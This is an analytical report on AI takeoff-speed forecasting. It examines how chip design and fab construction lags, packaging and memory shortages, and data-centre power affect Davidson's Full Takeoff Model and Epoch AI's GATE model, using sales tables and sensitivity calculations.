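Suppose T is 10. Improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but any further improvement in A has no effect. Doubling T to 20 would raise the ceiling from 100 to 400. If AI development worked like this, a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would soon stall.

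Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Developers had little reason to look for ways to get the most out of a fixed amount, and one short of compute could not have tested methods designed for much larger runs. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Software progress could then still be fast, but in a different direction.

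The reply weakens the inference from past progress but does not show that the alternative algorithms exist. Evidence on how well AI agents can research a narrow, well-defined problem is not encouraging so far. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared the cost of their improvements with the cost of human ones. The agents found cheap gains at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and better agents may do better.

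AI companies could measure the trade-off directly by giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive. As a cheaper method, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

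## How the assumed lags compare with real construction times

If software research ran short of computing power, progress would depend on how soon new chips arrived. Davidson's one-year delay looks reasonable for chips that existing fabs can make, but too short for gains that require new fabs. GATE's default settings cannot reproduce the growth in AI computing power in 2025. But some of that growth came from taking over factory capacity that had served other customers, and the industry cannot keep doing that for long.

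### From a finished design to most of the world's chips

Each chip must go through design, tapeout, fabrication and packaging in sequence, but other work overlaps with these stages. Memory makers produce the memory and builders put up the data centre while the foundry processes the logic wafers, and engineers who have finished one chip start on the next. The interval between releases is therefore a poor measure of the lag. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, writes that the industry used to introduce a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, but each generation could take longer than that if several were in development at once.

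The components of a chip enter production at different times, so Epoch AI estimates when chip designers used each one by shifting quarterly shipments back by that component's manufacturing lag. A one-year delay between design and release covers wafer processing and packaging, and leaves some months for tapeout, correcting errors and waiting in the foundry's queue. That delay seems realistic for a chip that fits existing production lines, unless a shortage doubles the queue.

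The next stage, from first sale to widespread use, is easier to measure. NVIDIA's H100 first appears in Epoch AI's sales estimates in the third quarter of 2022. The totals below add up those estimates and include the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

| Quarter | H100 and H800 chips sold | Their share of AI computing power sold since January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 6,000 | 3% |
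| Q4 2022 | 32,000 | 14% |
| Q1 2023 | 64,000 | 26% |
| Q2 2023 | 183,000 | 44% |
| Q3 2023 | 316,000 | 58% |
| Q4 2023 | 442,000 | 66% |

The new chip passed half of the total about a year after its first sales. The true date was somewhat later, because the estimates leave out chips sold before 2022 and cover some designers only from later years.

This fits the stock turnover in Davidson's model fairly well. An H100 does just over three times the work of its predecessor, the A100, but cost about twice as much, so buyers got roughly 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar. If the stock is twice yearly production, as Davidson assumes, and spending stays level, such a chip takes 16 months to make up half of the stock's computing power. Spending was growing quickly, which shortened that time.

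Buyers can switch even faster when a new chip uses a familiar process. NVIDIA made the H100 and its successor, the B200, on closely related versions of the same TSMC process. It sold about 200,000 B200s in the last quarter of 2024, the first quarter for which the estimates include them, while the H100 took about a year to reach that number. Some of the difference is due to NVIDIA being a much bigger customer by the time the B200 came out. Old chips also stay in use for a long time. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that a generation of NVIDIA chips tends not to fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power until about four years after its introduction.

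### How long a fab takes

Epoch AI based GATE's two-year timescale on VerWey's study of 635 fabs. The fabs took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* and TechSpot report more recent figures from Exyte, an engineering company that designs and builds fabs. These figures also include the time for permits and design.

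| Region | Start of construction to production, 1990–2020 | Permits and design to production, recent fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 months | |
| South Korea | 20 months | |
| Taiwan | 21 months | 19 months |
| Europe and Middle East | 23 months | 34 months (Europe) |
| China | 23 months | |
| Americas | 24 months | 38 months (US) |
| Southeast Asia | 26 months | |

Taiwan's recent figure covers more of the work than its old one but is still lower. Exyte attributes the slower pace in the United States to permits and to builders not working around the clock. American fabs were already taking longer to build during VerWey's period, with construction times rising from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Size seems to matter little, since the largest fabs, which can start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took between 655 and 731 days depending on the region.

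GATE's lag of two years is a good match for construction time alone. Its range of one to four years also covers slow American projects, but one year is shorter than any regional average. Davidson's conservative delay of 2.5 years is long enough to build a fab in Taiwan and process its first wafers, which takes months, but it is too short for a fab in the United States or Europe. Taiwan's pace may matter more than a simple average suggests, because Taiwan does 92% of the most advanced contract chipmaking, according to VerWey.

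Production also starts well before a fab reaches full output. The share of working chips per wafer rises as engineers gain experience with a process. Ning and colleagues' figure of three to four years covers only the time before a new foundry can begin production. Expanding an existing fab probably takes less time, since the land, permits and power connections are often already there. VerWey excludes these expansions, although TSMC and Samsung often expand this way.

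### Whether one year can cover both kinds of gain

Suppose a better chip that fits existing fabs takes six months to reach the market, and one that needs a new fab takes another 22 months for construction. The average lag is then one year if 27% of gains need a new fab. With the American construction time of 38 months, that share falls to 16%.

Shares this low are plausible for a short period, since NVIDIA delivered the B200 generation without waiting for a new type of factory. But the improvements designers can get from existing manufacturing processes are limited. As they use these up, more of the remaining gains will depend on new processes, and the average delay will rise. A one-year average may therefore suit the first year or two of a takeoff but be too short for the rest.

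Past experience is also an unreliable guide to the delay, because chipmakers plan ahead. They often buy more land than they need at first, as VerWey notes, and they can put up a building while their engineers are still developing the process it will house. Much of the construction is therefore normally finished before the research ends. If AI suddenly produced a better process that nobody had planned for, construction would not have begun, and the construction time would be added to the research time.

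### When every supplier has to expand

VerWey's 635 projects were spread over three decades, or about 21 a year. Toolmakers could supply that many without greatly expanding their own capacity. In a takeoff, chipmakers everywhere would want more machines at once, and machines make up more of a new fab's cost than the building, which accounts for only 20–40%.

The chip shortage that began in 2020 was a mild version of this. In SVMI's *More Fabs Seen In Chip Boom*, an analyst at the trade association SEMI describes how record investment by companies such as TSMC and Samsung lengthened the wait for equipment. The industry sped up some fabs, but most of the projects under way were already known in 2020, so its quick response consisted largely of fabs planned before the shortage.

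Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the hardest case because ASML is the only supplier. If ASML needed a new factory to raise its output, and that factory took as long to build as a fab (22 months), chipmakers could put up their own buildings in the meantime but would have no additional EUV machines to install in them. Completing both projects would take between 22 months, if they overlapped completely, and 44 months, if they did not overlap at all. Tapeout, wafer processing and packaging would add six months, for a total of 28 to 50 months. Davidson's 30 months is near the low end of this range and would require the two projects to overlap almost completely.

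The evidence that mass construction slows builders down is fairly weak. China completed 14 new fabs in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average construction time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. The United States built fewer and fewer fabs and became slower. Practice seems to help a country's builders, and Exyte also gives experience as the main reason for Taiwan's speed. But these countries bought their tools on a world market, and none of these cases shows what happens when toolmakers run out of capacity.

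SEMI expected construction of 18 new fabs to start in 2025 and most of them to begin operating in 2026 or 2027, according to Semiconductor Digest. That schedule is in line with the old averages, although it is based on plans rather than finished fabs.

### Packaging, memory and borrowed factory capacity

Current AI chips combine three components: a logic die that does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, and advanced packaging that joins the two through a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, all three have been in short supply relative to demand since 2023.

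Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, however, are scarcer for AI companies than logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies. The rest of those dies went into other products, so AI companies could get more by outbidding other customers, without a new fab. They had almost no other customers to outbid for packaging and memory, so suppliers had to add capacity.

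Packaging capacity seems to have grown fairly quickly. Epoch AI found that it was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The worst of the shortage lasted between half a year and two years, depending on whether one dates it from late 2024 or 2023. Epoch AI estimates that packaging fell from 19% of spending on AI chip components at the start of 2024 to 15% at the end of 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%. Memory may have become scarcer or more expensive, or designers may have used more of it per chip, but spending shares cannot separate higher prices from larger quantities. Memory makers can convert lines that produce ordinary memory, but beyond that they need new fabs, with the construction times shown in the table.

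The spare logic capacity matters for Davidson's assumption that spending on chips grows by 22% a year. Recent growth in AI chips looks much faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, with chips improving 1.35-fold and their number growing 1.65-fold. The world's AI compute has actually grown about 2.6-fold in the past year. If chips improved as much as projected, their number nearly doubled.

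The 22% applies to chip production as a whole, so this does not refute it. Production of AI chips can grow faster than the total for as long as AI can take a larger share. Suppose the output of advanced logic grows at 22% a year, continuously compounded, while the number of AI chips doubles every year. Starting from 12% of that output in 2025, AI would need half of it after three years and all of it after four and a half. Makers of phones and computers would presumably raise their bids long before then. Once AI used all of the output, the supply of AI chips could grow only as fast as new fabs opened.

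A takeoff that began now could draw on a reserve of existing factories, provided that packaging and memory production kept up, but by the 2030s that reserve might be gone. None of the models has a parameter for the size of this reserve, which could easily matter more than whether the design delay is one year or two.

### Data centres and power

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are ready to install and warns that getting them online can take more time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag between NVIDIA recording a sale and OpenAI being able to use the chips. Neither GATE nor Davidson's model represents this lag separately.

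An existing site can expand quickly. Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI, grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 200,000 in five and a half months, between September 2024 and February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power capacity doubled every ten months over roughly the same period, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difference implies that computing power per watt improved by about 40% a year, so most of the growth in computing capacity came from building bigger sites.

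OpenAI has grown at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), its computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew 17-fold over those two years.

These figures show that a shortage of power has not yet stopped the leading companies from installing chips very quickly, but not how long a new power connection takes, because a site that opens today may have been in planning for years. Record-breaking sites are also the ones where things went well. Keeping up the same growth rate requires much larger projects each time. Two more years of tripling would bring OpenAI alone to 17 gigawatts, about as much as 13 million American homes use.

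Power is a much tighter limit for data centres than for the factories that make the chips. VerWey cites an estimate that a leading fab uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet used as much as 1.5 million homes do, or about 30 such fabs.

### Installed computing power and GATE's cost curve

The newest estimates show slower growth than the doubling every seven months that Cunningham and colleagues cite. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of chips, are recorded.

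Those numbers are for sales. Epoch AI estimates that the installed stock tripled in 2025, so buyers added at least 200% of what they had at the start of the year. In *GATE*, the stock can grow at the inverse of the two-year timescale, or 50% a year, before adjustment costs become significant. That is at most a quarter of the rate at which buyers added to the stock in 2025.

How badly the cost curve fits depends on the starting stock. GATE begins in 2025 with 10²⁸ FLOP a year. Epoch AI's later sales estimates total about 5 million H100 equivalents by September 2024, or 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year at GATE's assumed speed for an H100. GATE's figure is much lower because Epoch AI discounted capacity that developers could not use for AI. That discount is fair when estimating how much AI work the chips can do, but it makes less sense in the cost curve. The curve represents the difficulty of producing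 more hardware, and factories have to produce a chip whether or not its owner uses it well.

| Starting stock (FLOP per year) | Spending in the first year | Gross additions | Growth after 30% wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (GATE's default) | $200 billion | 128% | 98% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁹ | $200 billion | 42% | 12% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁹ | $800 billion | 79% | 49% |

With its default stock, GATE roughly doubles the world's AI compute in the first year, which is too slow but not absurd. With a realistic stock, compute grows by 12%, and by only 49% even if initial spending is $800 billion, the top of Epoch AI's range. The default stock is unrealistically small, which makes it harder to see how steep the curve is.

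At GATE's base price, the chips needed for the actual growth, a tripling of a stock of 1.5 × 10²⁹, would have cost $300 billion. The default curve raises the cost to $11.7 trillion if the planner buys everything in one yearly step, or $3.5 trillion if the stock grows smoothly through the year. With the exponent and timescale in Epoch AI's ranges that raise costs least, the totals are $1.3 trillion and $750 billion, respectively. These figures exclude the cost of replacing worn-out chips.

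The base price may be wrong rather than the curve, because it includes NVIDIA's profit and any premium for scarcity. Google paid its suppliers an estimated $4,059 for a TPU v6e, one of its own AI chips, which does 93% as much work as an H100. At that price, tripling the stock smoothly would cost about $500 billion under the default curve, which is believable. GATE's curve could therefore be roughly right if chips cost far less than $30,000 to make, but the default price, a realistic stock and the default curve cannot all be right.

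Much of the logic capacity behind the fast growth in 2025 already existed, so that growth also doesn't show that fast growth will stay cheap. A gentle curve may describe supply well until AI uses most of that capacity. After that, even the default curve could be too gentle for sudden increases in demand.

Counting operations also understates how much more useful the installed chips have become. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

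### Whether AI would change the lags

AI could shorten some of these stages a good deal. Tapeout, for example, is largely computer work. AI could also help a fab learn a new process. If better analysis of faults raised the share of working chips from 50% to 80%, the same number of wafers would yield 60% more working chips without any new machines. Better scheduling could also reduce the time wafers spend waiting between machines.

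Construction times offer the clearest evidence that production lags could be shorter. A fab takes twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan, even though the physical constraints are the same. Robots could build day and night, and AI could prepare permit applications in hours. But permits exist to limit harm to the environment and local communities, so how long a government takes to approve one is partly a political choice, which better applications would not change.

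The physical steps limit how much time all of this can save. Suppose, for illustration, that checking a finished design takes five months and making and packaging the first chips takes seven. AI that did the checking ten times as fast would cut the total from 12 months to 7.5, but making it a thousand times as fast would save only another two weeks. Any further savings would have to come from faster manufacturing. Physical work also limits how quickly fabs can be built. Taiwanese builders already need only 19 months, and it is unclear how much faster even very capable robots could be, or how soon there would be enough of them.

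The argument for longer lags is that large orders lengthen the foundries' queues. This happened in the recent shortage, after a far smaller rise in demand than a takeoff would bring. Shortages could also appear further up the supply chain. Ning and colleagues point out that five companies control over 90% of the supply of raw silicon wafers. Each constraint may be easy to remove by itself, but it takes time to notice it, order the equipment and wait for delivery.

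Both arguments seem right, but for different kinds of gain. AI that can do an engineer's desk work would arrive before robots that can build factories, so it would probably first shorten the wait for designs that fit existing fabs, perhaps to well under a year if the foundries are not overbooked. The same AI would make chips more valuable and lead every chipmaker to order from the same few toolmakers at once. The wait for gains that need new fabs could then grow beyond the 2.5 years that Davidson treats as conservative, at least until robots can do much of the construction.

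## How much takeoff speed changes when the lag changes

If improved chips from new fabs can take longer than 2.5 years to arrive, Davidson's range for the hardware adoption delay is too narrow. How much that matters depends on how strongly takeoff speed responds to the delay. In Davidson's ranking of the Full Takeoff Model's parameters, the delay is not among the top seven, but the ranking holds for a single set of assumptions about everything else. In simple calculations with other assumptions, a longer delay may add a couple of weeks to takeoff or more than double its length.

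### Davidson's ranking of the parameters

To find out which parameters matter most, Davidson and Epoch AI changed each one from its conservative to its aggressive value and left the others unchanged. Davidson ranks the parameters in the summary of his report that Open Philanthropy published.

| Rank for takeoff speed | Parameter |
|---|---|
| 1 | Compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks |
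| 2 | Compute gap between AI for 20% of tasks and AI for all of them |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty: how much faster research goes when effort doubles |
| 4 | Returns to software research |
| 5 | How much easier hardware and software research is to automate than other work |
| 6 | How much the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research |
| 7 | How far extra thinking time can replace training compute |

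Neither the delay nor the returns to hardware research are on the list. The ranking implies that going from no delay to a 2.5-year delay changes takeoff less than any of these seven parameters does. It is unclear how much less, because the summary gives only the order and omits the length of takeoff at delays of 0, 1 and 2.5 years. Epoch AI calls the analysis "superficial".

Some of the parameters at the top have large effects. Davidson reran the Monte Carlo analysis with a median training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, and the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. (The *Description* gives the original median as 3.6 years.) Part of the fall comes from smaller compute gaps, because the gap cannot exceed the total training requirement. In a simple version of the model without help from AI, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years and a 100-fold gap takes two to three.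 The median takeoff also falls, from about four years to three, when the model allows for the possibility that research is easier to automate than other work.

The ranking also depends on the range Davidson chose for each parameter. He considers compute gaps from tenfold to 100-million-fold, but delays only up to 2.5 years. If toolmakers had to expand before chipmakers could, the delay might reach four years. Widening the range to include four years could raise the delay's rank without any change to the model.

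The absence of hardware returns does not show that the hardware loop, or its delay, is unimportant. Even the lowest of Davidson's historical estimates, about four doublings of hardware efficiency per doubling of research, is a high return, so varying the parameter within the range of those estimates would never switch the loop off.

Davidson also compares the simple version with the full simulation, which adds the delay, a stock of chips separate from yearly production, the parallelisation penalty and other complications. Without any help from AI, takeoff lasts about eight years in the simple version and about 12 in the full simulation. The four extra years are the combined effect of these additions, so we can't tell from them how much the delay contributes.

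The lags that Davidson leaves out of the model may matter more to his forecast than the one he includes. He lengthens takeoff by roughly 30%, or about 11 months on a three-year takeoff, to account for the time it takes to deploy AI in research, move workers to new tasks and collect training data. He bases this adjustment on judgement rather than simulation. He also raises the probability of a takeoff shorter than one year by about 10 percentage points, mostly because AI capabilities might jump.

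### A delay also postpones the start of takeoff

Slower chip production postpones both the start and the end of takeoff. If a delay holds back some gain in hardware efficiency, effective compute reaches any given level later by roughly

postponement in years = gain held back ÷ yearly growth of effective compute

with both in continuously compounded percentages. This leaves out the further slowdown that occurs because AI running on fewer or worse chips does less research.

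Davidson's growth rates without help from AI start at 23% a year for hardware efficiency and 151% for the effective compute in the largest training run. A one-year delay in better chips holds back 23% growth in effective compute, which postpones the start of takeoff by 0.15 years, or about eight weeks. Once developers can no longer concentrate more of the world's chips in one training run, effective compute grows at only about 92% a year. More chips contribute 22 percentage points of this, better software 31, and better chips 39. The same delay then postpones each level of effective compute by 0.42 years. An eight-year takeoff therefore becomes about three months longer, because the delay postpones its end more than its start.

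AI's own research changes both numbers in the division, the rate at which chip designs improve and the rate at which effective compute grows. Suppose that by the end of takeoff, AI is improving chip designs by 150% a year and effective compute is growing at 300% a year. A one-year delay then postpones the end by half a year and the start by only 0.15 years, so takeoff becomes about four months longer. If faster software progress raised the growth of effective compute to 1,000% a year, the end would also move by 0.15 years. The delay would then have no effect on the length of takeoff, even though it held back a 4.5-fold improvement in chips.

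A forecast of when AI can do everything is thus more sensitive to the delay than a forecast of takeoff speed is. In the example with 300% growth, the date moves by six months and the length of takeoff changes by four months.

A longer delay in chip production also means that software must be better when takeoff starts, because takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability. By then, more of the easy software improvements have been used up, but more finished chip designs are also waiting for production. The net effect could be a faster or a slower takeoff.

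### Why changing one parameter at a time can mislead

The two-loop equation used earlier shows how much the lag's effect on takeoff speed depends on the other parameters. Suppose research capacity must grow 10,000-fold. As before, the hardware loop has a strength of 1, and the software loop has a strength of either 0.2 or 3.

| Delay in the hardware loop | Takeoff with weak software | Takeoff with strong software |
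|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 years | 2.30 years |
| 1 year | 13.0 years | 2.95 years |
| 2.5 years | 18.0 years | 2.97 years |

The first year of hardware delay adds more than five years to takeoff if software is weak, but only about eight months if it is strong. Another 18 months of delay adds five more years with weak software and about ten days with strong software. The delay should therefore rank near the top of a modeller's list of parameters that influence takeoff speed if they expect weak software, and near the bottom if they expect strong software.

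*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a written review of Davidson's report, argues that his sensitivity analysis is misleading if the effect of one parameter depends on the others, because it tests each parameter only with the others at their default values. The reviewer suggests measuring the average effect over the plausible values of all the other parameters. If the two software strengths in the table were equally likely, the average effect of the first year of delay would be about three years, which is far from the effect in either case. The reviewer therefore also wants to see how pairs of parameters interact. For the delay, the most informative parameter to pair it with would probably be the returns to software research.

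The reviewer also proposes calculating how strongly each parameter correlates with takeoff speed across the Monte Carlo runs. This would take little work because the runs already exist. But a correlation does not isolate the effect of a parameter that tends to vary with others. Davidson links the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment, for example, so the correlation for each growth rate would partly reflect the effects of the others.

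The parallelisation penalty is an example from the FTM itself, although it concerns the date of full automation rather than takeoff speed. The penalty is an exponent. At 0.7, doubling research effort makes progress 62% faster, and at 0.1 only 7% faster. According to *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation least with aggressive values for the other parameters, more with Davidson's best guesses, and most with conservative values. With the exponent at 0.7, full automation arrives in 2027 under the aggressive values and in 2040 under the best guesses. Slow research has less time to add up when the simulation ends 13 years earlier, and the same probably applies to slow chip production.

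If fabs took four years to build, improved chips would arrive later and the number of chips would also grow more slowly. A test that lengthens the delay but leaves spending growth at 22% a year covers only part of this effect, perhaps the smaller part. To find out how slow construction affects takeoff, a modeller should change the delay and the spending growth rate together.

The Monte Carlo analysis varies all parameters at once but leaves out long delays. Davidson draws half of the values for each parameter from between the best guess and the conservative value, uniformly on a log scale, and the other half from between the best guess and the aggressive value. The delay is therefore between 1 and 2.5 years in half of the runs, and longer than about 1.6 years in only a quarter. Davidson notes that this procedure never produces a value outside the range. (The model's code repository instead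 describes the limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would allow a few longer delays.) The simulated takeoffs last from 0.8 years at the 10th percentile to 12.5 at the 90th, but this spread is little help in estimating the effect of a four-year delay.

The published takeoff lengths also cover only runs in which AI can do all cognitive tasks before 2100. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page on the model's website, reports that 89% of runs meet this condition. A longer delay could push some of the slowest runs past 2100, which would remove them from the sample and make the typical takeoff look shorter. The effect is probably small for delays of a few years, but an analyst could account for it by also reporting how many runs miss the 2100 cutoff.

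### What the variants of GATE test

The natural way to test the lag in GATE would be to run the model at both ends of Epoch AI's ranges for the timescale and exponent of the adjustment cost, and compare how long automation takes. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) compares two versions of GATE, but changes things other than the adjustment cost.

Their GATE A is the default model. GATE B adds three obstacles:

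| Change in GATE B | What it represents |
|---|---|
| A research "wedge" of 10 | AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it |
| Investor uncertainty | There is a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks |
| No movement of workers | People whose tasks AI takes over do not switch to other tasks |

None of these alters the price of expanding the compute stock quickly. The comparison therefore tests whether economic obstacles prevent explosive growth, and provides little information about chip production. In GATE A, growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks. In GATE B, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, but still reaches more than 30% around full automation.

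These results also omit how many years it takes to get from one level of automation to another, which takeoff speed depends on. They give only the economy's growth rate at each level. A change that doubled the time between levels could leave the growth rate at 40% automation much the same.

Investor uncertainty does affect chip purchases indirectly. Together with the wedge, it lowers initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, while the wedge alone barely changes it. Suppose chip spending falls in the same proportion, and the planner would otherwise have added 100% to the compute stock in a year. With GATE's default cost curve, the planner still adds 84%, because buying more slowly lowers the price. Without an adjustment cost, it would add only 62%. A steep cost of expansion thus makes compute growth less sensitive to investment, which may be one reason these obstacles change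 GATE's growth results so little.

GATE also leaves out the scenario in which chip production matters least, where software improves rapidly by itself. Potlogea and Ho say the model does not allow the kind of software intelligence explosion people usually have in mind, because software efficiency can rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the entire economy grows at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year. Since AI progress in GATE always requires a growing supply of compute, testing the adjustment cost would probably overstate its importance for anyone who expects that scenario.

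When Epoch AI launched *GATE*, it left the model's robustness to later work, but reported that the world could automate most tasks within two decades even with modest returns to hardware and software research. Two decades is long enough to build several generations of fabs, so this finding is compatible with either a large or a small effect of production lags on takeoff speed.

The test should use many closely spaced values. Epoch AI warns that the solver, the program that searches for the planner's best plan, can make errors, especially for unusual parameter values, and recommends checking surprising results by changing the settings slightly. If the length of automation jumped when the timescale went from 2.0 to 2.1 years, a solver error would be a more likely cause than the economics of chip production.

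### The same chip in different models

If a new chip does ten times as much computing for the same price and spending stays on its old path, the models differ in how soon half of the benefit reaches the compute stock. This takes 0.7 years with stock turnover alone, 1.7 years with a fixed one-year delay added, and 3.1 years with GATE's adjustment cost instead of the delay.

Takeoff speed also depends on how far AI must progress during takeoff and how much of that progress comes from sources other than hardware. These times alone therefore don't show that takeoff is slowest in GATE, or that a one-year delay makes it a year longer.

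Suppose everything except the new chip multiplies effective compute by ten each year, and engineers finish designing the chip on the day takeoff begins. The table shows how long takeoff lasts for three sizes of the compute gap.

| | Half of the gain arrives after | Takeoff for a 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better chip | | 1.00 years | 2.00 years | 4.00 years |
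| Stock turnover alone | 0.7 years | 0.40 years | 1.15 years | 3.02 years |
| Turnover and a one-year delay | 1.7 years | 1.00 years | 1.40 years | 3.05 years |
| Turnover and GATE's adjustment cost | 3.1 years | 0.71 years | 1.50 years | 3.24 years |

With the 10,000-fold gap, a one-year delay lengthens takeoff by only 12 days, because nearly all of the benefit arrives before takeoff ends, with or without the delay. GATE's adjustment cost lengthens takeoff by less than three months, about as much as a fixed delay of 2.5 years would.

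The late half of the gain also matters less than the early half, because takeoff depends on the factor by which effective compute grows. Going from one to 5.5 times the old stock is half of the gain in absolute terms but 74% of it on a logarithmic scale.

With the tenfold gap, the one-year delay makes takeoff two and a half times as long, because the chip arrives just as takeoff ends and contributes nothing. Any longer delay, such as 2.5 years, would have the same effect.

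Which model's lag slows takeoff more also depends on how long the takeoff is. A fixed delay slows a short takeoff more than GATE's adjustment cost does, because no improved chips arrive at first, while with the adjustment cost some arrive immediately. The adjustment cost slows a long takeoff more, because the rest of the improved chips spread slowly, but with a fixed delay the stock catches up quickly once they start to arrive.

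The example exaggerates the effect in a short takeoff, because a tenfold improvement is unlikely to be ready on the first day. AI would have to design it during the takeoff, and it would arrive in many smaller steps. But the example also leaves out the feedback from better chips to AI research. In the two-loop equation with weak software, this feedback turned a one-year delay into more than five additional years, because every new generation of chips depended on the one before.

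### When the lag matters most

The lag can affect takeoff speed only if AI-designed chips would otherwise contribute much before takeoff ends. Davidson's simulations suggest most of this contribution comes late. His summary for Open Philanthropy lists how fast hardware, software and the economy improve in the years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks.

| Time before full automation | Hardware efficiency doubles every | Software efficiency doubles every | World output doubles every |
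|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Each figure is the median for its column across the simulations, so a row does not describe any single run. Hardware efficiency improves only slightly faster five years before the end than ten years before. One year before the end, it is doubling about every four months, or a tenfold improvement in a year. Software is improving even faster by then, which limits how much a hardware delay can slow the final stage.

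Judging by the table, takeoff in the FTM should be less sensitive to the hardware delay when economic growth marks its end than when capability does. Output growth reaches 20% a year between five and two years before full automation, when the sharpest acceleration in hardware is still to come. One might expect the economic measure to be more sensitive, since new technology usually takes years to affect the economy, which would leave more time for AI-designed chips to play a part.

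This order of events is probably unrealistic. Davidson points out that the FTM has no lag between developing AI and deploying it, so its growth rates for world output are too high. If deployment took years, rapid economic growth could come after full automation became possible. But a later endpoint makes the production lag more important only if a shortage of computing power limits growth, and ordinary machines and buildings might be scarcer. Davidson guesses that even an unlimited number of AI workers would raise output only about sixfold if physical capital stayed fixed. Once AI labour is that abundant, getting more chips a year earlier would add little to growth.

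An endpoint more sensitive to the lag is the year when the world can run a given number of human-level AIs. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests ten billion as a sign that AI's total cognitive ability far exceeds that of humans. With Davidson's best guess of 10³⁶ FLOP for training, the world could run about ten trillion such systems as soon as the first one was ready, so it would already have passed this endpoint. If training took only 10²⁸ FLOP and each system needed as much compute to run as before, the world could run only about 100,000 at first. Effective compute would have to grow another 100,000-fold to reach ten billion. Software could provide some of that growth, but chip supply would matter far more than in Davidson's main scenario.

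Requiring enough chips to replace every worker usually changes the length of takeoff in Davidson's model by less than a year. This result depends on training requiring a lot of compute, which ensures that the world has built an enormous number of chips before takeoff ends.

Extra thinking time could make chips more important again. AI models often give better answers when they think for longer, so a smaller training run may be enough if developers have plenty of compute for running the result. Davidson estimates that including this option in his takeoff model brings full automation forward by about five years in his best-guess scenario. The reviewer, commenting on a version of the takeoff model without this option, argued for including it. Developers who rely on extra thinking time reach full automation partly by using more compute on each task, so a chip shortage could hold them back at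 that point.

Software progress may also depend on hardware more than the models assume. In the FTM and GATE, doubling software efficiency doubles effective compute regardless of the size of the training run. The reviewer cites experiments by Droppo and Elibol in which the advantage of transformers, the networks behind today's leading language models, over an older type, LSTMs, grew with the amount of compute. The compute an LSTM needed to match a transformer rose as the 1.18th power of the transformer's compute. If late chips leave a developer with a tenth of the expected compute for training a transformer, the equivalent LSTM compute therefore falls by a factor of 15 instead of ten. If future algorithms behave the same way, a production lag would also reduce the benefit of better software.

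The FTM already includes another link between hardware and software, because software research needs compute for experiments. The reviewer doubts that this limits research severely, because researchers can often test a new architecture with several orders of magnitude less compute than a leading training run uses, and the amount they need might not rise over time. If so, software research could continue at nearly full speed while new chips were in production.
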